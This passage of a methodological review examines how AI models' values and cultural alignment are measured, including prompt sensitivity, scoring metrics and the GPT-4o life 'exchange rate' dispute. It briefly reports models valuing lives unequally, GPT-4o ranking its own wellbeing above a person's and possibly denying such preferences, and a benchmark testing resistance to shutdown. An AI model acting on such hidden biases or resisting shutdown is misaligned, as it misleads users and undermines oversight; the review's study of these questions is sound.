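| Layout and spacing | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels (such as numbers for letters) | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
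| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.062 |

On average, 21.3% of the variants of a belief-style question produced an answer other than the usual one, compared with 15.1% for factual questions. By this measure, about 70% of the instability in tests of values is general sensitivity to prompts, and about 30% is specific to questions without a right answer. The part specific to these questions is largest when the presentation of the options changes and almost disappears when only a few words change.

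The option-order consistency of 0.485 for factual questions looks suspiciously low, because these models usually get most easy factual questions right in any order. Kamal and colleagues say they converted substituted labels back to the original options, but they don't say they did this after shuffling the options. If they compared letters instead of content, a model that always chose the same answer would look inconsistent because that answer's letter changed. Without the option-order row, average consistency is 0.910 for factual questions and 0.863 for belief-style ones. The gap is smaller but remains, and general sensitivity still accounts for about two-thirds of the instability.

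The measure also counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" the same as a complete reversal. Neighbouring options on an opinion scale are often close in meaning, while a factual question has one right answer and several wrong ones. Some of the extra instability on belief-style questions could therefore be small changes in strength, which would hardly affect a country comparison.

More recent studies have also found that answers are fairly robust to changes of wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to the 62 Political Compass propositions with their answers to paraphrases. The correlations across propositions were 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French, although they ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 for individual models and languages. However, a correlation does not detect a uniform shift, such as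 every answer moving one step to the left.

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, checked for such shifts by giving eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Repeated runs of the same model varied little. Average scores on paraphrased items correlated at 0.99 with scores on the originals and differed from them by 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5. This equals 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the between-country yardstick that Khan and colleagues used. The two figures come from different questionnaires, and averaging over several items lets opposite errors cancel out, but the result is still good evidence that some measured beliefs of newer models do not depend on the exact wording.

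### Sampling and the choice of score

Even with fixed questions, an evaluator has to decide how to sample the answers and how to compare them with people's answers. Libovický tested both choices with four small open models (LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5), with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. He gave them 143 prompts based on the World Values Survey, in English, German and Czech. He asked for either a number alone or step-by-step reasoning followed by a number, and used either greedy decoding or sampling. To avoid refusals, he replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life". This changes the question, since a person with no religion could easily think religion is very important in human life.

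His simplest measure is the mean squared difference. For each question it takes the gap between the model's average answer and the country's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, squares it, and averages the squares over all questions:

MSD = (1/n) × Σ (model average − country average)²

Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. The measure ignores how answers are spread around the average. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the spread into account by comparing the share of answers that each option receives:

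KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the model's share for an option, q is the population's share, and the sum runs over the options. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The American answers on the importance of religion show how differently the two measures can behave. The table scores three hypothetical models against them.

| Hypothetical model | Average answer | Squared difference | KL divergence |
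|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "rather important" | 0.67 | 0.010 | 1.43 |
| Gives the four options 10%, 45%, 40% and 5% | 0.53 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Picks an option at random | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The squared difference favours the second model and KL divergence favours the third. Americans are divided almost evenly on this question, so a model that picks at random closely matches them. On both measures, it also scores better than a model that always gives the option nearest to the American average. A model can therefore score well by answering at random, though it would score badly when compared with Morocco, where 89% of people chose "very important".

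In Libovický's experiments, squared difference and KL divergence often gave conflicting results, with a correlation of 0.47 across all models, languages and countries. When LLaMA 3 answered in English with numbers alone, switching from greedy decoding to sampling brought it closer to Americans on squared difference (from 0.098 to 0.073) but took it further away on KL divergence (from 1.71 to 2.99). An evaluator could use the same answers to argue that sampling made the model more like Americans or less like them, depending on the measure chosen.

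The largest effect of sampling appeared in Mistral. These are its mean squared differences from the American averages, with English prompts:

| Prompt | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

For comparison, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. With reasoning and sampling, Mistral was about as close to Americans as Czechs are to Germans. With reasoning and greedy decoding, it was nearly three times as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians. Of the six countries that Libovický compared, the closest to Mistral was the United States with sampling and China, at a distance of 0.152, with greedy decoding.

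The table also shows why varying one setting at a time isn't enough. Asking for reasoning roughly halved Mistral's distance from Americans when answers were sampled and doubled it under greedy decoding. If one evaluator tested the effect of reasoning only with sampling and another only with greedy decoding, they would reach opposite conclusions even though both reported their results accurately.

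Mistral is an extreme case, though. With English prompts, sampling brought the answers closer to the American averages in all eight combinations of model and prompt type, but the median improvement was about 0.04, a quarter of the 0.166 in the example. Part of the improvement is also arithmetic, because national averages tend to lie away from the ends of the scale, and averaging varied answers moves a model's score away from the ends too, whether or not the variation resembles disagreement between people. Larger and newer models may behave differently from these four.

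Studies also need to sample enough answers. Libovický found that the mean squared difference settles to within 0.005 of its final value after about 100 samples, while KL divergence takes several hundred. Even an error of 0.005 is more than half the difference between the United States and Britain. Only four of the earlier sampling-based studies in his review drew at least 100 samples.

Both measures treat each question separately, but people's answers to different questions are often correlated. Suppose half of a population says that religion is very important, and half says that mothers of young children should stay at home. Of those who say yes to the first, 60% say yes to the second, compared with 40% of everyone else. The correlation between the two answers is 0.2. Now suppose a model says yes to both in half of its runs and no to both in the other half. It matches the population exactly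 on each question, so its squared difference and KL divergence are both zero. But the correlation between its answers is 1, and it never answers as a religious person who approves of working mothers would.

Libovický's self-correlation distance detects this kind of mismatch. It treats each run of the questionnaire as one respondent and calculates the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, first across a country's respondents and then across the model's runs. It combines the differences between the two sets of correlations into one number. This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between the six countries, and from 1.17 to 2.13 between Americans and the models prompted in English.

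Mistral did best on the other two measures when it used reasoning and sampling, but that configuration had a self-correlation distance of 1.62 from Americans. A model whose answers were completely unrelated to each other would have a distance of at most 1.66, so Mistral did little better on this measure. Its answers were too strongly correlated, with an overall correlation strength of 2.80, compared with 1.66 among Americans. Averaged across runs, its answers were close to the American figures, but within each run they were more strongly correlated than a typical person's.

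Some of that rigidity may come from the procedure. Libovický asked all 143 questions in one conversation, so the prompt for each question included the model's earlier answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that earlier answers influence later ones, and that the strength of the influence depends on the model, its release and its instructions. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which used models to simulate survey respondents, splitting a set of questionnaires into separate prompts changed scores by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations on average. Starting a new conversation for each question wouldn't solve the problem, because the evaluator couldn't tell which answers belong to the same simulated respondent.

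### Letting the model answer in its own words

A narrow test can also make a model look less aligned with a culture than it is. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models to answer ten World Values Survey questions as a well-educated, married man of 52 from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States. The questions came in four formats: the usual options, the options in reverse, free text with an instruction to take a clear stance, and free text with an invitation to speak freely. GPT-4o then converted the free text into survey answers. The researchers scored each reply by how close it came to the country's answer, with 100% for a perfect match.

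They concluded that alignment is stronger when the model can answer freely. Averaging their results over the five models is a way to check this. The averages below use only the English prompts, because three of the four Bengali columns in the paper repeat the English results shifted by one place.

| Country | Usual options | Reversed options | Free text, clear stance | Free text, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
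| Bangladesh | 72.8% | 72.9% | 77.6% | 71.6% |
| Germany | 69.2% | 70.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| United States | 58.6% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 66.8% |
| Average | 66.8% | 66.3% | 68.9% | 70.3% |

The advantage of free text comes mostly from the United States. Llama 3.3 scored 47% there with the usual options and 78% when it wrote freely but had to take a stance, so an evaluator who used only multiple choice would have underestimated the match. For Germany, the same free-text format gave the worst results of all. One of the two free-text formats scored highest in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country. If format made no difference, the expected number would be 7.5, and 10 or more would occur about 15% of the time.

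Reversing the options barely changed the overall average, but individual results moved by about 8 points on average. GPT-4's score for the United States fell from 74% to 49%. Some of this is sampling noise, since there were only ten questions and the temperature was 0.7. The pattern still shows that a study can find no average effect of option order while an evaluator who tests one model and one country gets a very different result.

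Besides letting the model answer freely, the free-text formats changed the question and the scoring. The survey asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable abortion is, whereas the free-text prompt asked for an opinion on the proposition "Abortion is always justifiable". Someone who would choose 7 on the scale might well disagree with that proposition. GPT-4o also had to interpret each reply before it could be scored. Kabir and colleagues checked 200 of its interpretations by hand and agreed with about 96%, with most disagreements on God, abortion and homosexuality. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury (2025) add in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that producing an answer is inherently harder for a model than choosing one from a list, so a difference between open and closed formats can reflect the difficulty of the task as well as the model's values.

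Kabir and colleagues also gave the models Hofstede's questionnaire and reported more statistically significant correlations when the models answered in free text. For each dimension, however, they correlated the models' ranking of only three countries with the real ranking. Three countries can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of a perfect correlation.

Between 5% and 7% of the free-text replies for Germany and the United States took no position that could be scored, while all of those for Bangladesh took one. Kabir and colleagues see this as a sign of cultural knowledge, because people in secular societies often treat religion and abortion as private matters. But more than 99% of Germans in the World Values Survey said how important religion was to them, so evasive replies don't match how Germans answer surveys, though they may match how some Germans talk.

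Other comparisons suggest that answers are more stable when models don't have to choose a label. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) had eight models judge short stories and varied which of two paired concepts the question named. The models' judgements differed 27% of the time when they chose from labels and 8% when they answered in a sentence.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a similar contrast between statements and decisions. Across five versions of each prompt, scores on a standard values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for decisions in realistic scenarios. The steadier decisions are not necessarily more accurate, though, and they may still differ from the values a model reports in a questionnaire.

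## Tests of whether a few answers predict other values and actions

Even when a test gives the same result in every format, an evaluator can draw false conclusions by applying that result too widely. She may be relying on either of two assumptions, and one can be false when the other is true. If she measures a model's individualism and infers that it also shares American attitudes to authority, she assumes that a model with one of a culture's values has its other values too. If she sees the model rate kindness highly in a questionnaire and infers that it will give kind advice, she assumes that it acts on the values it states.

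### From some values to others

A language model's opinions on one topic do not always predict its opinions on others. Khan and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and others, who found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave liberal answers but expressed notably conservative views on religion. An evaluator who asked it only about religion would have misjudged its politics overall.

To test the assumption more broadly, Khan and colleagues used Hofstede's six dimensions and the 65 countries with complete human scores. They split the countries at random into five groups of 13 and gave one group to each of their five models, which answered the questionnaire as a typical person from each country. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups countries with similar scores into a chosen number of clusters. They ran it on all six dimensions, then on each of the 62 smaller sets, from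 single dimensions to sets of five. If a few dimensions are enough to characterise a culture, the smaller sets should produce much the same clusters as the full set.

They measured the match with the Adjusted Rand Index, which counts pairs of countries. Suppose that all six dimensions put countries A, B and C in one cluster and D, E and F in another, while power distance alone puts D with A, B and C. Six countries make 15 pairs. Both groupings put four of these pairs together (AB, AC, BC and EF) and keep six apart (A, B and C from E and F), so they agree on ten pairs. That sounds high, but random groupings with the same cluster sizes would agree on 7.6 pairs on average. The index subtracts this chance agreement from both the actual figure and the maximum:

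ARI = (10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6) = 0.32

Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. The index can also be negative. If C and D had swapped places, the groupings would agree on only seven pairs and score −0.11.

Khan and colleagues found that agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with many, for both the human scores and the models'. Countries that are similar on power distance may differ widely on indulgence, so part of the weakness comes from the survey's dimensions rather than the models. The narrow test is still inadequate, because an evaluator who has measured one dimension knows little about the other five.

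The rise above 0.8 is not evidence that many dimensions predict the rest, because the full set contains every smaller set. Agreement would climb towards 1 as dimensions were added, even if no dimension predicted any other. If the six dimensions were unrelated and equally spread out, the squared distances between countries on one dimension would correlate at √(1/6), or 0.41, with those on all six. The correlation would be 0.71 for three dimensions and 0.91 for five. A better test would cluster the countries on three dimensions and compare the result with clusters from the other three.

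Khan and colleagues compared the models' clusters with the models' own full clustering, and did the same for people. This shows how much the dimensions overlap, but not whether a model that matches Japan on one dimension also matches it on others. Because only one model answered for each country, k-means may also have grouped some countries together because the same model answered for them.

The strength of the groupings also depended on which dimensions were included. Including indulgence strengthened the human groupings most, and including masculinity weakened them most. For the models, including uncertainty avoidance strengthened the groupings most, and including long-term orientation weakened them most. Khan and colleagues do not state how many clusters they used, and that number can change every value of the index.

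### Imitating a country

If a model's default answers don't match those of people in a country, a company might instruct it to answer as someone from there. Khan and colleagues tested two such prompts on the 180 questions and 15 countries from their format experiment. One, adapted from earlier research, told the model to convince readers that its answers came from a typical person in the country. They created the other with DSPy, a tool that automatically searches for a better prompt, using half of the questions and people's answers to them.

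If each set of answers is a point in a space with one axis per question, the average distance between a model and a country was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries with the adapted prompt, and 1.94 times with the optimised one. Even for the best single model, the ratios were 5.66 and 1.38. Khan and colleagues concluded that people from other countries are better proxies for a country's opinions than a model told to imitate that country.

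That comparison holds the models to a strict standard, because a country's point is an average over its respondents, while a model at a temperature of zero gives one answer per question, as a single person would. People often differ widely from their own country's average. On the importance of religion, a randomly chosen American typically differs from the American average by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure is 0.33 for a German, 0.24 for a Turk and 0.13 for a Moroccan, or about 0.29 for the four countries combined. If Khan and colleagues' yardstick of 0.114 is the standard deviation of national averages, two countries typically differ by 0.16 on a question. A real person would then be about 1.8 times as far from the national average as another country is, which is close to the models' ratio of 1.94. This estimate is rough because it uses only one question and four countries, but a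 ratio of 1.94 is weak evidence that the models' answers were unlike a person's.

The models could have done better by working out each national average and choosing the nearest option, which would typically miss by only about 0.10. But the prompt asked for a typical person's answers, which differ from an average.

The other ratio is too large for this explanation. Multiplying 0.16 by 6.14 gives 0.98, almost the full length of the scale. Even if two countries differed by only 0.114, the models would have missed by 0.70, while random answers would miss most averages by less than 0.5. Poor imitation alone can hardly produce errors that large, so the calculation needs checking before anyone relies on it.

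A fairer test could average many sampled answers from the model, or compare the model with individual people. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) compared models with individual people without using a questionnaire. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and translated them all into 14 languages. Three people per story and language wrote down the story's moral, for 588 human answers in all. Seven models did the same task while playing a native speaker from the relevant country. Wu and Piper used embedding models to score how similar the morals were in meaning.

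Morals from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled a person's moral more closely than another person's moral in the same language did. The five smaller models did not reach this level. The result seems to contradict Khan and colleagues, but much of the difference may come from using the similarity between two people as the baseline. If people's answers scatter around a centre with a standard deviation of σ, two random people are typically √2 × σ apart, while a model at the centre is only σ from each of them. A model that always gave the most conventional moral would therefore seem about 30% closer to people than they are to each other. Wu and Piper themselves suggest that the large models approximate such a centre.

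A model that answers like an individual scores worse when evaluators compare it with national averages, but if they compare it with individuals, answering like an average raises its score. An evaluator who wanted a particular verdict could therefore choose the baseline that produced it.

Wu and Piper also found that most models' morals for a story varied less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. This may not reflect a lack of cultural variety, because the human morals came from different people, while each model's morals all came from the same model. Among people, morals in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011, which was not quite statistically significant. Most of the human variation was therefore between individuals. To isolate culture, the researchers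 would need to compare a model's variation between languages with its variation over repeated runs in one language.

### From stated values to decisions

Researchers have also asked whether a model's stated values predict its choices. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reported alignment rates mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and a best result of 0.653 for GPT-4o mini, both of which are now old models.

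*Knowing But Not Doing* compared five American and five Chinese models, most of them newer, with 47 people in the United States. All of them first completed a 40-item questionnaire on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence and power. They then chose what to do in situations taken from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 had written an action to express each value in each situation, and the researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 questions with four options each. Grok 4 answered a tenth of the questions, the other models answered all of them, and each person answered just over a hundred.

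This gave ten questionnaire scores and ten choice frequencies to compare. Their correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values, one or two unusual scores can change a correlation a lot, so the difference between models and people means little. It matters more that both correlations are low, because an evaluator who knew only a model's questionnaire scores could not predict with much confidence which values its advice would favour.

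A low correlation could arise even if models act on their values, because the questionnaire rates every value separately, while each scenario requires a choice among four actions. In one scenario, a parent learns that their former partner plans to take their three-year-old to a new girlfriend's house. The options include insisting on being consulted about all future plans and proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. Someone who cares about power could still think the meeting is better advice. The models' choice frequencies correlated at 0.99 or more with each other and at 0.99 with the human average, which may mean that the actions written for some values were simply more sensible. The models also only selected multiple-choice answers and did not carry out any of the actions.

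The study's robustness checks are some of the best evidence that certain value measurements are stable. Rewording the prompt changed the choice frequencies by 2.5% and the questionnaire scores by 9.3%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 or 1.0 did not significantly change the choices of the four models tested. For every model, scores on a Chinese version of the questionnaire correlated with the English scores at 0.954 or higher. The choices and the questionnaire scores are both fairly stable but disagree, so they probably measure different things, and repeating the questionnaire would not make them agree.

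The decisions were steady partly because they were averaged over many questions. Each value appeared as an option in about 6,000 scenario questions but in only about four questionnaire items, so the effects of wording on individual choices had far more chance to cancel out in the scenarios. The 2.5% figure supports a claim about a model's overall pattern of advice, but it doesn't show that a user who rewords a request will get the same advice.

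Steering also worked better here than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. When researchers named a value and asked four models to pick the action that best matched it, the models picked correctly 88.7% of the time. When the models had to play a person who held that value, accuracy fell by 3.9% on average for the worst-affected model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by up to 6.6% on a single value. An instruction that names a value is easier to follow than one that names a country, because the model does not have to infer what people in that country believe.

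Models' statements and actions also diverge outside multiple-choice tests. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios and found consistent mismatches, even when the models reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue reduced the mismatch more than intervening in the reasoning did.

The size of the gap between the values a model states and the choices it makes depends on how researchers measure it. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for 24 models, once from abstract comparisons between pairs of values and once from choices in moral dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both parts, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract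 comparisons and the researchers excluded those answers from the ranking. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

Removing the "depends" answers leaves few decisions from which to build a ranking, so the correlation becomes unreliable, and the drop doesn't mean that the models became less consistent. A model that answers "depends" to both the abstract question and the dilemma has given the same answer twice. An evaluator could use these results to argue either that Llama's stated values predict its choices well or that they barely do, depending on whether the abstract questions allowed a neutral answer.

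### Advice and effort

Some stated preferences predict behaviour very well. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, covered five leading models. The researchers asked each model which it preferred in every pair of 72 entities. In separate conversations, they asked which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

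Advice about donations is close to the original question, so a strong correlation is less surprising than it would be for a more distant task. The correlation still matters to users, who may take a model's ranking as neutral advice. The researchers also told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences.

The link was weaker when Slama and colleagues measured how well models performed tasks. They told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no significant relationship. For one of the two that did better, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks involving web searches and computer security, but they had too few trials to detect a small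 one.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when the reward is an outcome they prefer. They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as policies or lives saved in different countries, and fitted a ranking that predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They were told that each text was for a competition and that, if it won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models compared the texts without knowing which outcome was attached.

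Texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). When the researchers instead directly told the models to try hard, the resulting texts won 76.8%, which shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell. Texts written for harmful causes won 40.5% against texts with no cause attached, so a described consequence can affect quality. The models' own rankings had no detectable effect on quality, even though they predicted further choices of the same kind very accurately.

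*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices with uncertain outcomes. The inferred preferences described the models' actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. Measuring preferences from behaviour may therefore be more useful when an evaluator wants to predict behaviour.

### Behaviour in different countries

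Tests that observe behaviour can also be too narrow, because a model may behave differently in another setting. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) tested 13 models for six behaviours, including political bias, implicit stereotyping and resistance to being shut down. An AI system wrote the scenarios, and Gemini 3 Flash played the user and then scored each conversation from 1 (behaviour absent) to 10 (strongly present). The researchers set the conversations in 12 countries and compared them with a baseline that specified no culture. All the conversations were in English.

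Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.78 for political bias in the baseline but averaged 2.72 across the 12 countries. This was the largest of 78 differences, one for each combination of model and behaviour. An evaluator would have called the model strongly biased after running only the baseline, but nearly neutral after running only the country versions. The 95% confidence intervals for 64 of the 78 differences include zero. The other 14 are more than the about four that chance would typically produce. Five of the 14 concern political bias, and the baseline score is higher in all five.

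Each baseline figure comes from only nine conversations, so many real differences could have gone undetected. The topics also differed by setting, since baseline scenarios tended to involve the American divide between conservatives and progressives, while those set in non-Western countries involved religious and colonial disputes. The gap for Claude may therefore exist because it handles some disputes more neutrally than others, rather than because it treats users differently by country.

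The scores also depend on the automated judge. To choose a judge, Ayad and colleagues had 60 people, five from each country, decide whether a model in a short dialogue showed the behaviour fully, partly or not at all. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same label as the majority 67.7% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.63 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The candidate judges' labels varied less between countries than people's did, so an automated judge may miss real cultural differences.

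However, annotators in the same country often disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.28 and ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. France had only five annotators, and they agreed so little that their majority label is an unreliable standard for evaluating any judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the dialogues and supplied a reason beside each possible answer, which may have influenced the annotators.

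Wu and Piper's study shows how much a result can change with the judge. They had two models label the story morals with Schwartz's values. GPT-4o labelled 35.9% of the human morals as expressing none of the ten values, while Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled only 4.8% that way. For model-written morals, the figures were 2.6% and 0.1%. The difference between people and models was in the same direction with both judges, but it was 33 percentage points with GPT-4o and 5 with Gemini.

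## The dispute over whether GPT-4o values lives unequally

In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues then asked the same model a similar question with a neutral answer available, and it chose the neutral answer every time. Both results appear to be genuine. The dispute is over what each result measures, and the answer depends on details of method that summaries usually omit.

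### From forced choices to an exchange rate

Mazeika and colleagues work mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They showed a model two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to reply with one letter. Their main set had 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In the nationality experiment, each outcome was a number of people from one country surviving a terminal illness. The researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order, at a temperature of 1.0, giving 20 answers per pair.

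They turned these answers into utilities, numbers that represent how much a chooser prefers each outcome. Their method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, because the same chooser does not always give the same answer. The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

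where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean utility of 1.0 and y has 0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The fraction comes to 0.71 and Φ(0.71) is 0.76, so the model should choose x 76% of the time. Fitting works in the other direction: a program searches for the means and standard deviations that best reproduce the observed choices.

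The next step converts utilities into a trade-off. For each good, such as lives saved in Japan, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of saving one person, since ln 1 is zero, and the slope a measures how much utility rises as the number of people grows. An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that a fitted utility model treats as equal to one unit of another. If two countries have the same slope, N₁ lives in the first are worth N₂ lives in the second when

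a ln N₁ + b₁ = a ln N₂ + b₂

which rearranges to

N₂ / N₁ = exp((b₁ − b₂) / a)

The slope is in the denominator, inside an exponential, so it matters a great deal.

| Gap between the countries (b₁ − b₂) | Exchange rate if a = 0.5 | Exchange rate if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 7.4 | 148 |

With the standard deviations used above, the gap of 0.5 means that the model picks the favoured country 76% of the time when one life is at stake on each side. This moderate preference is the same in both columns. Whether it produces an exchange rate of 2.7 or 12 depends only on how strongly the model's choices respond to the number of lives. A rate of ten can therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or from a weak one in a model whose choices depend little on whether an option saves ten people or a hundred.

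If the slopes differ, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. Suppose the first country has a slope of 0.4, the second has 0.5, and both have the same b. One life in the first country is then worth one in the second, but 1,000 lives in the first are worth only about 250 in the second. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by combining comparisons in both directions into one figure. They also left out any good whose utilities fitted the curve with a mean squared error above 0.05. That rule is sensible, but it still permits a typical error of 0.22 in a utility, which could triple an exchange rate if the slope were 0.2. Errors at different quantities would partly cancel out, so the real effect should usually be smaller.

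GPT-4o's rates put the 11 countries in this order, from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. For religion, Muslims came first, followed by atheists, Jews, Hindus, Buddhists and Christians, and the model treated about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. In a third experiment, on years of healthy life for particular individuals, GPT-4o appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The chart of that experiment has a scale from 0.00001 to 1,000, and low slopes can easily produce ratios of that size.

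Mazeika and colleagues called these results "deeply ingrained biases" and noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. They had collected preferences from 23 models, but their exchange-rate charts show only GPT-4o, so readers cannot tell from the charts whether it was typical or extreme.

### What the original robustness checks cover

Mazeika and colleagues checked robustness far more thoroughly than most early studies that used the Political Compass Test. They tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on questions translated into six other languages, questions with altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and questions with typing errors. They also reworded the questions, renamed the options (for instance as "Red" and "Blue"), and placed the questions after long extracts from software engineering tasks. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly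 with one another, and the correlation stayed above 0.99 when they changed the temperature.

This is good evidence that the general ordering of outcomes does not depend on one prompt. It is much weaker evidence for the exchange rates, because a correlation across many outcomes mostly reflects the large differences between them. Suppose a test covers two countries and the quantities 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the fitted exchange rate between the countries is ten. If a new wording removed the difference between the countries, the rate would fall to one, but the old and new utilities would still correlate at 0.91, since saving 1,000 people would still rank far above saving one. Checking the exchange rates would require comparing the rates themselves between wordings.

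The checks also kept two features of the test fixed. The model always had to choose A or B, and the options for saving lives described only the people who survived, not the people in the other option. Critics later changed both features.

### Adding a neutral answer

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving the life of a person from one country with saving the life of a person from another, using the same 11 countries. In one version, the model answered on a five-point scale: strongly prefer A, somewhat prefer A, no preference, somewhat prefer B, or strongly prefer B. The other version dropped "no preference." Because the scales differed only in that option, this comparison is cleaner than most of those in the same paper's hiring task.

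Khan and colleagues presented each of the 55 pairs of countries in both orders and repeated this three times, so each scale produced 330 answers. On the five-point scale, all 330 were "no preference", and every country scored exactly 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model had had even a 1% chance of answering differently each time, the probability of 330 identical answers would have been only about 4%. On the four-point scale, the scores differed and produced a ranking of the countries.

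Khan and colleagues always compare one life with one life, while the original test by Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers. They average ratings instead of fitting utilities, so their test cannot produce an exchange rate. The four-point version of their test also lets the model express a mild preference, whereas the original allowed only "A" or "B". They say in a footnote that their scoring differs and that the forced version reproduced the original's high-level finding.

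The comparison of single lives is still directly relevant. When N is 1, the logarithm is zero, so the difference in utility between the options is b₁ − b₂, the gap between countries without any influence from the slope. If GPT-4o valued a Japanese life ten times as much as an American one, a choice between one of each should be easy, and it could have answered "somewhat prefer". The test does not measure the slope, so it can cast doubt on a large gap but cannot show what the exchange rate should be.

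Khan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o "consistently indicates equal valuation of human lives regardless of nationality". That goes a little beyond the model's answer, since "No preference" may mean that two lives are worth the same or that the model declines to rank them. The demonstration is also narrow compared with the paper's other experiments, with one model and one wording of each scale. They present it as a case study in how a test's design can produce a desired result, and it succeeds as one, because an evaluator could publish the results from either scale alone and they would appear complete.

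### Does choosing "A" every time mean indifference?

Behavioural economists have long used forced choice, and they know that some people have no preference between the options. Mazeika and colleagues argue that their method can already detect a lack of preference. They say a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter, whatever the options are. Averaging over both orders of the options then gives an even split. The table uses invented figures to show how this would work in a comparison of Japanese and American lives, with ten answers in each order.

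| Behaviour of the model | Chooses Japan when Japan is A | Chooses Japan when Japan is B | Overall share for Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Always prefers Japan | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Leans towards "A" and towards Japan | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% |

The fitted utilities in the first row would be equal, because Φ(0) is 0.5. An evaluator who used only one order would have recorded the same behaviour as a complete preference for Japan.

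In the researchers' own example, GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car and chose whichever option was labelled "A". When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. The label affected its choice only when the two options were close in value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar habit but favoured "B". Across a wide range of models, averaging over both orders also helped fitted utilities predict new choices more accurately.

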